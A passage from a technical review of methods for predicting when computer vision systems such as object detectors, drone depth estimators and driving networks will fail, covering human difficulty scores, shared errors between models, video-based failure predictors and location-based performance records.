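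These results link human difficulty to accuracy more directly than the comparison by class does, but they also show that human difficulty is a limited warning signal. A system that rejected the hardest ImageNet photographs would discard about two correct answers from ResNet-50 for every wrong one. Even among photographs that people recognised at a glance, ResNet-50 was 14 points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, so something that viewing time did not capture made the ObjectNet photographs harder for the network.

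Mayo and colleagues also tried to predict viewing time from three measurements of a network: how early it learned an image, how deep in the network its answer settled, and how large a disturbance it took to change the answer. Together, these measurements correctly sorted 47.7% of photographs into three difficulty groups. The first two tracked human difficulty only for photographs that the network classified correctly, so they fail on the misclassified ones, which are the most important for predicting failure.

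For detectors, the main limitation is that the team cropped each photograph around its object. This removed clutter and the need to search, so minimum viewing time measures how hard an object is to recognise once someone has found it. A detector that misses a cyclist in a busy street may have failed at the search. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) keeps the whole scene but measures how long people take to understand it. Participants viewed 277 images and pressed a key once they understood what was happening, and the researchers compared these times with a score computed from the image.

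Minimum viewing time may be more useful for checking a test set than for monitoring a detector. Mayo and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of the scores on current benchmarks come from images that are easy for people. A developer can check whether a test set contains enough hard cases by measuring a sample of a few hundred images, which costs only hundreds of dollars.

### Sending hard images to a slower detector

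*Optimizing the Trade-off between Single-Stage and Two-Stage Deep Object Detectors* (Soviany and Ionescu, 2018) used a difficulty score to choose a detector for each image. Images that scored below a threshold went to a fast detector, and the rest went to a slower, more accurate one. The score came from a smaller version of Ionescu and colleagues' model, with a Kendall's tau of 0.44.

The team tested this on about 5,000 PASCAL VOC photographs and compared it with sending a randomly chosen, equal share of images to the slow detector. The table gives the results with MobileNet-SSD as the fast detector and Faster R-CNN as the slow one.

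| Share sent to the slow detector | Mean average precision, random choice | Mean average precision, choice by difficulty | Seconds per image, choice by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.690 | 0.698 | 2.43 |
| 50% | 0.713 | 0.743 | 4.13 |
| 75% | 0.745 | 0.764 | 6.12 |
| 100% | 0.784 | 0.784 | 7.74 |

When half the images went to each detector, choosing by difficulty recovered 65% of the accuracy gap between the two detectors, compared with 40% for random choice. It took a little over half as long as running the slow detector alone. With SSD300 as the fast detector, choosing by difficulty recovered 65% of the gap and random choice recovered 30%. *Continuous Trade-off Optimization between Fast and Accurate Deep Face Detectors* (2018) extends the approach to face detection and adds a difficulty score designed for images of people.

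The experiment is evidence that a score based on human search times is related to how hard images are for detectors, because the fast detector lost more accuracy on images scored as hard. But routing and failure prediction have different goals. Routing helps when the slow detector succeeds where the fast one fails. If both fail, a failure predictor should still flag the image, but sending it to the slow detector wastes several seconds.

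Some of the hardest images may have been too hard for both detectors. In the table, sending the hardest quarter to Faster R-CNN raised mean average precision by 0.031, and sending the next-hardest quarter as well raised it by another 0.045. SSD300 showed the same pattern. If the score had picked out the images where the slow detector helps most, the hardest quarter should have gained the most.

The measure complicates this reading because it ranks both detectors' boxes together, and their confidence scores may be on different scales. That may be why an even random split between the detectors scored 0.713, below 0.725, the midpoint of the two detectors' scores.

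Random choice is also a weak baseline. The difficulty model took 0.05 seconds per image and MobileNet-SSD took 0.07, so the system could have run the fast detector on every image instead in almost the same time. It could then have used the number, size and confidence of the reported boxes to decide which images needed the slow detector. Soviany and Ionescu did not compare their score with this alternative, which has the advantage of using evidence about the particular detector.

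## Whether difficulty belongs to the image or to the detector

Soviany and Ionescu's score came from human search times, yet it helped route images between two different pairs of detectors. This supports the idea that difficulty is a property of the image, so that one score could serve any vision system. If that is right, different systems should fail on the same images more often than they would by chance, given their accuracies.

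### Measuring shared failures

Two accurate systems agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency, or kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share they would reach if their errors were independent, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for systems with accuracies p and q.

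Suppose two detectors are each right on 80% of images. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84% of images, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means they fail on the same images, and a kappa of 0 means their failures overlap no more than they would by chance.

In this example, out of 100 images, both detectors fail on 12 and each fails alone on 8. An engineer who knew every failure of the first detector could flag those 20 images for the second. The flags would catch 12 of the second detector's 20 failures, compared with 4 if the errors were unrelated. The other 8 flags would be false alarms. For equally accurate systems, the ROC area of such flags is (1 + kappa) / 2, here 0.75. A real predictor could do better on the second detector, because a graded score can reflect patterns that both detectors share and leave out failures specific to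 the first.

Kappa is harder to interpret when the detectors' accuracies differ. If one detector is right on 95% of images and the other on 80%, kappa cannot exceed 0.35, even if the weaker detector fails on every image that the stronger one gets wrong. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in comparisons with people, where a model's kappa necessarily approaches 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A low kappa between an old detector and a much better replacement may therefore mean only that the new one is right on most of the images the old one got wrong.

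### Images that every classifier gets right or wrong

Most research on shared errors concerns image classification. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, on altered photographs such as line drawings and silhouettes. The highest kappa on the line drawings was 0.79, between a network with 121 layers and one with 18. In all three experiments with altered images, the networks agreed with one another more than people did.

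The networks agreed much less with people. On photographs that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, kappa was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.33 between one person and another.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, looked for the source of the agreement between networks. They trained thirteen networks on ImageNet, mostly changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the training algorithm or the random starting values. Kappa was around 0.7 whatever they changed. All thirteen were right on 48.2% of the test images and all wrong on 14.3%. Had their errors been independent, with the same average accuracy of 69%, all thirteen would have been right on less than 1% of the images and all wrong on practically none.

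The team then compared eleven very different models, including CLIP. They found that 46.0% of the images were "trivial", meaning that at least ten models got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that at least ten got them wrong. Without these images, kappa fell sharply and was close to zero for many pairs of models. Some fall was guaranteed, because removing images on which two models agree lowers their kappa. Even so, the result suggests that a shared score can identify trivial and impossible images but is much less useful for the remaining 42.5%, where the choice of model matters.

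People can recognise the extremes too. Shown one trivial and one impossible image, they picked the one easier for a network 81% of the time. This is compatible with the low kappa between networks and people, because judging which of two extreme images is harder is much easier than making the same mistakes as a network. It also fits the results for human viewing times, which tracked classifier accuracy but gave only limited warning of individual errors.

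These percentages may not apply to detectors. In a follow-up by Meding and colleagues, the models' mean accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on images without one. A classifier that must give one label can fail by naming one object when the image's assigned label refers to another. A detector can report both, so it may not fail on the same image.

### Are errors becoming more alike?

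The clearest evidence for a trend comes from language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 of them into five groups by performance and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models, after a correction for chance agreement.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) found substantial overlap among 17 models that answer questions about images, but did not measure a trend. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Statistically, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

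*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) measured how errors change as small convolutional networks grow. It used the Jaccard index, which is the number of errors two networks share divided by the number that at least one of them makes. The index was 0.70 for networks of the same size with different random starting values, so each shared about 83% of its errors with the other.

The index was only 0.35 between the smallest and largest networks, mainly because the largest made only about 42% as many errors, not because very different images became difficult. These figures imply that roughly 87% of the largest network's errors were on images that the smallest also got wrong, but that the largest repeated only 37% of the smallest's errors. A predictor that had perfectly learned the smallest network's failures would therefore catch most of the largest network's failures, but more than 60% of its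 alarms would be false.

Models can also be similar to each other without being similar to people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models trained on web-scale data. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, was more accurate than people, but its results correlated with human accuracy on each image at 0.53, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. A difficulty score based on people may therefore suit some current models much better than others.

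### What makes objects hard to detect

Studies of detectors have mostly compared average performance on different kinds of object instead of calculating kappa. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, annotated objects in PASCAL VOC photographs for how much was hidden, which parts were visible and which side faced the camera. They compared two detectors of the time, one that matched object parts (FGMR) and one that combined several kinds of image feature (VGVZ).

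Ordinary average precision would have made this comparison unfair, because precision depends on how common the objects are. A detector that finds half of 1,000 objects and makes 100 false detections has a precision of 0.83. With the same recall and number of false detections but only 100 objects, its precision drops to 0.33. Hoiem and colleagues replaced the actual number of objects with a constant of about 743, which gives 0.79 in both cases. The table shows the resulting normalized average precision for aeroplanes.

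| Aeroplanes | VGVZ | FGMR |
|---|---|---|
| Not occluded | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Slightly occluded | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Moderately occluded | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Heavily occluded | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Smallest 10% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Next 20% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Middle 40% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Next 20% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Largest 10% | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Both detectors nearly always failed on the smallest and most hidden aeroplanes, and Hoiem and colleagues suggest that some objects are intrinsically harder to recognise. But VGVZ did more than three times as well as FGMR on fairly small and very large aeroplanes. The researchers think this may be partly because FGMR is more strongly biased towards exact side views, and aeroplanes of those sizes are less often seen from the side.

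Object size was the best single predictor of performance in the study. Occlusion severely impaired detection of individual objects, but few objects in the dataset were heavily occluded, so complete robustness to occlusion would have raised average precision by only a few points.

Later detectors have the same weakness with small objects. *Detect2Rank* (2014) combined three detectors and still missed most small objects, and *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) found that three newer models missed far more small objects than medium or large ones. To test occlusion, *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) masked parts of images from a small test set. When the masked share rose from 20% to 40%, mean average precision fell from 0.34 to 0.16 for DETR and from 0.30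 to 0.13 for Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design.

Other difficulties depend more on the detector. In a test on drone images, *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) reports that Faster R-CNN had higher average precision on trucks (0.47) than on buses (0.11), while RT-DETR did better on buses (0.27) than on trucks (0.20). A score that treated trucks as easier than buses would therefore fit Faster R-CNN but not RT-DETR. Both detectors had low average precision on pedestrians (0.10 for Faster R-CNN and 0.07 for RT-DETR).

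Different detectors also make false detections on some of the same images. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) collected images on which one detector, Co-DETR, reported objects that were not there. Most other detectors also produced many false detections on these images.

Crowding and lighting are harder to assess, because Hoiem and colleagues did not annotate them separately. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of traffic-camera images, includes crowding in a difficulty score that combines the number, size, density and overlap of boxes with disagreement between detectors. The developers used the score to balance the work of human annotators. Using it to predict failures would be riskier, because the boxes would have to come from a detector, and a detector that missed half a crowd would make the image look less crowded.

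Even two detectors with identical scores for every object size and level of occlusion may miss different objects. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) describes one detector that finds three of four people in each of several nearly identical images but misses a different person each time. A difficulty score for the whole image could correctly predict one missed person per image without showing which one.

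### Using one detector's predictor for another

A more direct test is to train a failure predictor on one detector and use it with another. In *Object Detection Difficulty*, Zhang, Kusy and colleagues (2023) came close to this with video. They scored the difficulty of each training frame as 1 minus Faster R-CNN's confidence-weighted F1 score on that frame. They then trained a small network to predict this difficulty from Faster R-CNN's internal features.

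At run time, the system sent easy frames to a fast detector that processes one frame at a time, and hard frames to a slower video detector that combines several frames. The team reused the scores learned from Faster R-CNN for YOLOX and Deformable DETR without retraining. The table shows how many points of mean average precision each system lost compared with running the video detector on every frame.

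| Fast detector | Video detector | Easiest 25% sent to fast detector | Easiest 40% | Easiest 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | FGFA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | RDN (local) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Deformable DETR | TransVOD Lite | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| YOLOX-s | YOLOV-s | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| YOLOX-l | YOLOV-l | 0.7 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| YOLOX-x | YOLOV-x | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

If the scores were useless for a detector, the loss should grow roughly in proportion to the share of frames, so the loss at 40% of frames would be nearly half the loss at 84%. For Deformable DETR and YOLOX-x, the loss at 40% is only 11% and 16% of the loss at 84%, so the scores work about as well as they do for Faster R-CNN with RDN. For YOLOX-s and YOLOX-l, the figures are 33% and 39%, which is not much better than choosing frames at random, although the scores still picked out the easiest quarter of frames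 fairly well.

Zhang, Kusy and colleagues conclude that their measure works for various detectors because most struggle with the same things, such as small and blurry objects. The results partly support this, but the team did not compare the reused scores with scores learned from each new detector's own errors. Frames on which both detectors fail also carry no penalty, as in Soviany and Ionescu's routing experiment.

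*FailureScope* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for language models by predicting the failures of held-out models. Predictions based on the most similar model's record had an ROC area of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote. If the same holds for detectors, the record of a similar detector will be more useful than a general difficulty score.

Some predictors will not work with a new detector without changes. Methods like *LFA* use a particular detector's internal features, and a new detector will have different ones. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds information about the scene and occlusion by combining a YOLOv8 detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. If an engineer replaced YOLOv8, the DINO features would stay the same, but the part of the predictor that compares the two sets would need retraining.

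### When to retrain the predictor

An engineer can reuse the same labelled images to retrain a failure predictor for a new detector, as long as those images were not in the new detector's training set. The ground-truth boxes describe the images, so they remain valid for any detector.

Smaller changes to the detector may require less adjustment. If developers retrain the same detector with new random starting values, most of its errors will probably stay the same, so the old ranking of images should still be useful. If a new version fails on 5% of images instead of 20%, the ranking may still hold, but the predicted failure probabilities will be far too high, and the engineer should at least recalibrate them. Changing the detector's confidence threshold also changes which objects it misses, even though the network is the same.

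An operator who cannot retrain the predictor can check it on a labelled sample of the new detector's results. The sample must be large enough, a problem that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines for kappa. With 160 images, two systems whose errors are unrelated will have a kappa above 0.15 or below −0.15 about one time in twenty.

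## Predicting failure from video

ALERT and the human difficulty scores use one image at a time, but most robots and cars record video. Video can help a failure predictor because some causes of failure show up only across several frames, and because a worsening situation can give a warning before the base system fails.

### What motion adds to a still image

A predictor can recognise the blur from a fast turn in a single frame. If the exposure time is short, though, every frame may be sharp while the view jumps sideways from one to the next, so the predictor needs a sequence to detect the turn. Similarly, it can recognise an overbright image from a single frame, but it needs a sequence to tell that the camera has just come out of the shade and is still adjusting.

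How much this matters depends on the base system. Many programs that estimate depth with one moving camera compare where the same point appears in successive frames. When the camera moves sideways, near points shift more than far ones, so the program can use the shift to calculate their distance. When the camera only rotates, the shift is the same at every distance and holds no information about depth. A drone that turns sharply can therefore get a bad depth map from clear images.

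Most object detectors process each frame separately, so motion affects them mainly through blur. Earlier frames can still help predict failures, for instance by showing a cyclist who is now half hidden behind a van.

### Predicting bad depth maps on a drone

Daftry and colleagues built their 2016 predictor for a small drone that flew through dense forest with one forward-facing camera. A program estimated depth from the camera's images, and a planner used those estimates to choose among 78 candidate flight paths, each 5 metres long.

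The predictor has two networks, both modelled on AlexNet, an early image classifier. One processes the current frame. The other processes a stack of optical flow fields from several consecutive frames, so it does not have to infer motion from raw pixels. A further layer combines the features from both networks, and a linear support vector machine converts the result into a failure score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less reliable images. The forest dataset was rather small for training the predictor from scratch, so the team pretrained the frame network on ImageNet photographs and the flow network on about 20,000 video clips of human actions.

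The training target is the share of candidate paths that the depth program correctly classified as safe or unsafe. If it classified 70 of the 78 paths correctly, the target is 0.90. To find the correct answers without hand labels, the team mounted a stereo camera beside the single camera. A stereo camera captures each point from two positions at once, so it can measure depth even when the drone is not moving. During the data flights, the team classified the paths using each camera's depth map and treated the stereo result as ground truth.

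This surrogate ground truth made it practical to label all 60,000 forest images, from both summer and winter. But glare that ruins the single camera's image can also ruin the stereo pair's, so the labels may be least reliable on some of the images that matter most. The target also gives every path the same weight, so a depth map that misjudges one path out of 78 scores 0.99, even if the planner picks that path and it leads into a tree.

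The team compared the learned predictor with a confidence score based on the depth program's own uncertainty, averaged over all pixels. The learned predictor did better on a version of the accuracy-coverage curve that uses mean depth error instead of accuracy. In ALERT's results, by contrast, the base system's own confidence often did better. The team gives no result for the frame network alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the learned predictor's advantage came from motion.

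### Did one predictor serve three depth programs?

Daftry and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other depth programs, one a neural network and the other a regression method. The predictor again beat confidence, most clearly for the regression method, which had the largest errors and whose confidence predicted failure little better than chance. They conclude that their predictor is "agnostic to the underlying perception system".

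The paper reports "similar experiments" with the other two programs but doesn't say whether the team retrained the predictor for each one. Their general method suggests that they did, because it runs the base system during training to obtain the targets. In that case, the predictor is independent of the depth program only in the weaker sense that ALERT is. If they used one predictor for all the programs, the result would be much stronger evidence that difficulty is a property of the image.

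### From alarms to flights

In flight, a failure score above 0.5 triggered an emergency manoeuvre. The drone moved sideways or vertically without rotating, for up to three seconds, until the score improved. This was meant to get it out of the glare and avoid pure rotation, which harms depth estimates. The paper does not explain how the system converts a predicted share of correct paths into a failure score, so it is unclear how bad a depth map had to be to reach 0.5.

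The drone flew at 1.5 metres per second and averaged more than 1,000 metres, or about 11 minutes, between interventions by the pilot. It flew on a light tether to comply with federal rules. The team tested it in forests with roughly one tree per 6 × 6 metres and one per 12 × 12 metres, and the predictor helped more in the denser forest.

The predictor and the manoeuvres worked well together in these flights, but it is unclear how much each contributed, because the team did not report flights with the same manoeuvres at random moments. Moving sideways improves this kind of depth estimate anyway, so some of the benefit may have had little to do with the timing of the alarms. There was also no ground truth during the flights to show which alarms were correct. In the flagged images, the team found overexposure, strong rotation between frames and open ground, which was new to the drone.

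The task was obstacle avoidance, so the results are weak evidence about object detection. The two tasks can fail on different images, since a drone can steer around a pedestrian without recognising a person, and a detector can find a person in an image that gives a useless depth map. An engineer could adapt the design by training it to predict the share of objects that a detector finds. Measuring that share would require hand-drawn boxes or a surrogate other than stereo depth, which gives the distances of objects but not their identity.

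Later work still uses automatic labels. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) trains a predictor for a stereo depth program, using true depth from a depth camera that is only occasionally available. The predictor also predicts which image patches have the wrong depth, so a robot can learn where in the scene the errors are.

### Learning which manoeuvre to fly

Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017), in *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight*, reused the drone predictor and studied what the drone should do after an alarm. It could move left or right for five seconds, or rotate 45 degrees either way.

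To collect training data, they carried the drone by hand through a forest for more than 20 kilometres. This produced 825 alarms, about one every 24 metres. At each alarm, they executed one of the four manoeuvres and recorded whether the vision system recovered. They kept several sufficiently different images from each alarm, 7,539 in total.

They then trained two classifiers, each of which estimates which manoeuvre the drone performed in a given image's case. One learned only from successful recoveries and the other only from unsuccessful ones. For a new image x, the drone picks the manoeuvre y with the highest ratio

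p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x),

where p₊ comes from the first classifier and p₋ from the second. Dividing removes the effect of how often the team had tried each manoeuvre. By Bayes' rule, if both classifiers are accurate, the ratio is proportional to the odds that manoeuvre y will succeed on that image.

In more than 6 kilometres of flight tests, the drone recovered after 66% of manoeuvres chosen this way, compared with 43% of those chosen at random. A pilot intervened after three failures in a row. If attempts were independent, three in a row would all fail about 4% of the time with learned choices and 19% with random ones.

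The drone flew an average of more than 1,200 metres between interventions, but this is not good evidence of an improvement on the earlier 1,000 metres, because there were only about five interventions in 6 kilometres and the two teams flew in forests of different density. It is unclear who or what decided the drone had recovered. It was most likely the predictor itself, since the listed equipment includes no stereo camera, so "recovered" may only mean that the alarm stopped.

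Saxena and colleagues observed that poor lighting, from overexposure to strong shadows, caused most of the failures. Much of that is visible in a still image, and their manoeuvre classifiers used only the features from the frame network, not optical flow. Saxena (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight*, extended the method to manoeuvres that the drone makes before any alarm, whenever it predicts that they will improve its vision.

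### Disagreement with a human driver

For a driving system, labels can come from a recording of a human's driving instead of a stereo camera. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to predict steering angle and speed from the car's recent steering and speed and four video frames spaced a quarter of a second apart. They counted a prediction as a failure when its steering or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount.

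A second network with nearly the same design learned to predict whether such a failure would occur now or within the next two seconds. The team split about 150,000 sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts, one for training the driving network, one for training the failure predictor and one for testing. The predictor's separate part is important because a network makes unusually few errors on its own training data. A predictor trained on the driving network's data would learn from too few failures, and perhaps from unrepresentative ones.

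The team then simulated handing the most hazardous moments to a human. They report the "safety gain" over a system that hands over at regular intervals, which reaches 349.9% when the human drives 40% of the time. This cannot be a gain in the number of failures avoided. Regular handovers should already avoid about 40% of them, and 4.5 times that is more than 100%. The figures do make sense if they compare the failures that remain. On that reading, the predictor avoided these shares of failures:

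| Time with a human driving | Regular handovers | Failure above 5° or 2 km/h | Above 7° or 3 km/h | Above 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 27% | 41% |
| 25% | 25% | 37% | 54% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 56% | 72% | 87% |

The predictor works much better for large disagreements than for small ones. Hecker and colleagues suggest that the strictest labels contain too much noise from the recorded steering and speed. The predictor also outperformed a common estimate of the driving network's uncertainty, obtained by running the network repeatedly with some units randomly switched off.

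However, disagreement with a human driver is a questionable sign of a vision failure. The driving network had no route information, so at a junction it might go straight on when the human turned. This would be labelled a failure even if the network had interpreted the scene correctly. Failures did cluster at junctions, so a predictor can score well partly by recognising junctions. Hecker and colleagues are more careful than the drone team about how far their predictor applies. They say it predicts failures for their own driving network, and other networks would need a newly trained predictor.

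### Learning from past takeovers

Test drivers in self-driving cars take control when the car prompts them to or when they feel unsafe. Each takeover marks a moment when something probably went wrong, with no extra labelling needed. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a recurrent network on up to ten seconds of data before each takeover, which BMW research vehicles had collected over three months. Its inputs were the car's state data and the number of objects the car had detected, but no images. The network predicted takeovers up to seven seconds ahead with over 80% accuracy.

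The same group added a camera in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022). The image model detected generally difficult situations, such as crowded junctions, several seconds ahead, while the model with state data detected sudden braking or swerving just before the takeover. Averaging their two failure probabilities gave an accuracy of over 85% seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate of 20%.

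These figures are less informative about ordinary driving than they seem. The dataset contained 14 hours of driving and about 2,500 takeovers, according to *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, an article from the group's university, TUM in Munich. If the driving were continuous, there would be a takeover every 20 seconds. The dataset more likely consists of short clips, perhaps with equal numbers from before takeovers and from normal driving. (Two sets of 2,500 ten-second clips would last 13.9 hours.) Takeovers are much rarer on the road. If the system checked normal driving once every ten seconds, a false positive rate of 20% would mean a false alarm about every 50 seconds.

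Takeovers are also noisy labels. A nervous driver may intervene when the car was doing fine, and a driver may not react to a missed object that causes no danger. *DRARL* (2025), which uses takeovers to improve a driving system, looks for the road users that caused each one and discards the takeover as "casual" if it finds none. A takeover also doesn't always mean the detector failed, because bad planning can cause one even when the detector found everything. TUM notes that the system can recognise only the kinds of situation that have already occurred in its data.

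### Failures that come from the model

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) argue in *ThirdEye* that monitors which look only at the input will miss failures caused by defects in the network itself. This objection is strong against monitors that only recognise unusual images, but weaker against predictors trained on the base system's own errors, because those can learn that the network often fails on, say, left-hand bends.

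Their alternative uses attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the steering command of a simulated car. One version measures how the maps change over time, on the theory that rapid changes indicate a network with low confidence. For each frame it computes

(1/N) Σ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ is the attention on a pixel at time t and N is the number of values in the map. As written, this measures less than the theory requires. The differences can be positive or negative and cancel out, so the result is just the change in average attention. If all the attention moved from the road to the trees, with the same total, the score would be zero. Averaging the absolute differences would avoid this.

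ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of more than 350 simulated failures, as much as three seconds ahead. Its advantage over an input-only monitor was largest when Stocco and colleagues had deliberately introduced defects into the driving network. The simulated task was lane keeping, without an object detector.

### Video-language models and a monitor for missed objects

Recent predictors mostly target the behaviour of a whole robot. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three general-purpose models, without training for the task, could classify situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe from the 2 to 32 most recent camera frames. On 34,912 labelled frames from three sets of robot recordings, Qwen classified situations best overall, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several settings.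 Using more frames helped only in some cases.

Farooq and colleagues also predict unsafe situations rather than detector failures. A robot heading towards a person is unsafe even if its detector has found the person, and a detector may miss someone at a safe distance. They usefully distinguish between warnings that come too early, too late or in time to act, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

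*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal features of the model that controls an object-handling robot to predict the robot's failures. Training on the period just before each failure raised early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative, at the same false positive rate. Kuhn and colleagues had used the same idea, training on the seconds before a takeover.

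The work closest to object detection uses a laser scanner instead of a camera. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a detector that finds road users in laser scans. It summarises the detector's internal features for each scan with simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum. A small network takes the summaries from several successive scans and predicts whether the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car.

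Unlike the drone study, this one measures what the earlier frames add. With otherwise identical settings, going from one scan to four raised the ROC area from 0.686 to 0.704. When the monitor had to catch 95% of the bad frames, the share of good frames it flagged fell from 82% to 76%. These gains are small. The detector missed an object in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, so a monitor at that setting would flag nearly four frames in five, and only about 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it flagged every frame. TRIM also cannot locate the missed object.

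Most of the improvement in ranking from using earlier scans came from a single scan, half a second old. In a version with more of the detector's features, the ROC area was 0.679 with one scan, 0.694 with two and 0.697 with eight.

The same monitor also appeared to predict later misses, with an ROC area of 0.697 half a second ahead and 0.687 a second and a half ahead. But Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that misses that persist from one scan to the next may partly explain this result. A stricter test would use only frames where the detector has missed nothing so far, and measure how well the monitor predicts when the first miss will occur.

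## Performance records for places

The predictors described so far judge a detector from the current image or the last few seconds of recording. Many robots and cars travel the same roads repeatedly, so they can also use the detector's past performance there. Gurău, Tong and Posner proposed this approach (*Fit for Purpose?*, 2016) after their group found that pedestrian detection worked very well in some places and often failed in others. Gurău, Rao and colleagues repeated the tests with a second detector (*Learn from experience*, 2017). Both papers call the running estimate of the detector's performance at each location a performance record.

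### Counting successes at a location

Each time the vehicle passes a location, the system compares the detector's boxes with ground truth or a substitute for it. It counts each true positive as a success and each false detection or missed pedestrian as a failure. The street scene at the start of this report, with six true positives, two false detections and four missed objects, would add six successes and six failures.

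Let θ be the chance that an observation at this location is a success. Nobody knows θ exactly, so the record holds a probability distribution over its possible values. Before the first visit, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is the Beta(1, 1) distribution. After k successes in n observations, Bayes' rule turns this into

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

The record therefore needs only two counts per location, and each new visit just adds to them.

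The system bases its decision on the probability that the detector is failing at the location, where "failing" means that θ is no higher than a threshold τ that the designer chooses. This probability is the share of the Beta distribution that lies below τ. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to an F1 score of 0.75.

Suppose that τ is 0.6 and the detector has succeeded in three of four observations. The distribution is then Beta(4, 2), and the probability of failing is the share of it below 0.6, which is 0.337. With twelve successes in sixteen observations, the observed success rate is the same, but the probability of failing drops to 0.126 because the additional observations make a true rate below 0.6 less plausible.

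### Offering or denying autonomy

At every location the vehicle either offers to drive itself or asks a human to drive. A wrong offer, made while the detector is failing, costs L_offer. A needless denial, made while the detector is working well, costs L_deny. If p is the probability of failing, offering has an expected cost of p × L_offer and denying has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L_deny. The vehicle should therefore offer autonomy when

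p < L_deny / (L_deny + L_offer).

The limit is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad and 0.25 when a wrong offer is three times as bad as the other error. The table uses both limits at τ = 0.6.

| Successes / observations | Probability of failing | Equal costs | Wrong offer costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.600 | deny | deny |
| 1 / 1 | 0.360 | offer | deny |
| 3 / 4 | 0.337 | offer | deny |
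| 6 / 12 | 0.771 | deny | deny |
| 12 / 16 | 0.126 | offer | offer |

When the costs are equal, one correct detection at a location is enough for the vehicle to drive itself there. That is very little evidence, so a cautious designer could require more by starting each location's record with a few imaginary failures.

### Matching by position or by appearance

A vehicle never stops at exactly the same points twice, so the system needs a rule for which past observations belong to the current location. Gurău and colleagues compared two rules. LOC uses every past observation within a set radius, measured by GPS, while APP keeps only those whose images also look like the current one.

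APP relies on experience-based navigation, which locates a vehicle by matching its camera image with images from earlier trips. It keeps several versions of each place, such as sunny and rainy ones, and finds those that best match the current view. Gurău and colleagues reason that if two images share enough visual features to locate the vehicle, a detector will probably do about equally well on both. At night, for example, APP should draw mostly on earlier night drives.

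APP is more selective than LOC, but it needs the current image. An operator can use LOC without one to mark the difficult stretches of a route before the vehicle sets off. LOC also captures some changes in lighting, because images are often too dark at the entrance to a tunnel and too bright at the exit, whatever the weather.

### Labels from a laser scanner

The test data came from Milton Keynes in England, where a car drove the same route eight times over six months. This gave 60 kilometres of driving and about 70,000 images, too many to label by hand. The car carried a laser scanner, so the team ran a separate pedestrian detector on the laser data and used its detections as surrogate ground truth. A tracking filter linked these detections from frame to frame to make them more consistent. The scanner is needed only to build the records, not to use them.

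A laser scanner supplies its own light, so its labels remain usable when darkness or glare spoils the camera image. This is an advantage over the stereo camera in the drone study.

The team tested the laser labels on images containing 3,627 hand-annotated pedestrians. They calculated the camera detector's F1 score on each image, once against the hand-drawn boxes and once against the laser detections, and the two scores were strongly correlated. Some images scored high against the hand-drawn boxes but low against the laser detections, because the laser had missed people the camera found.

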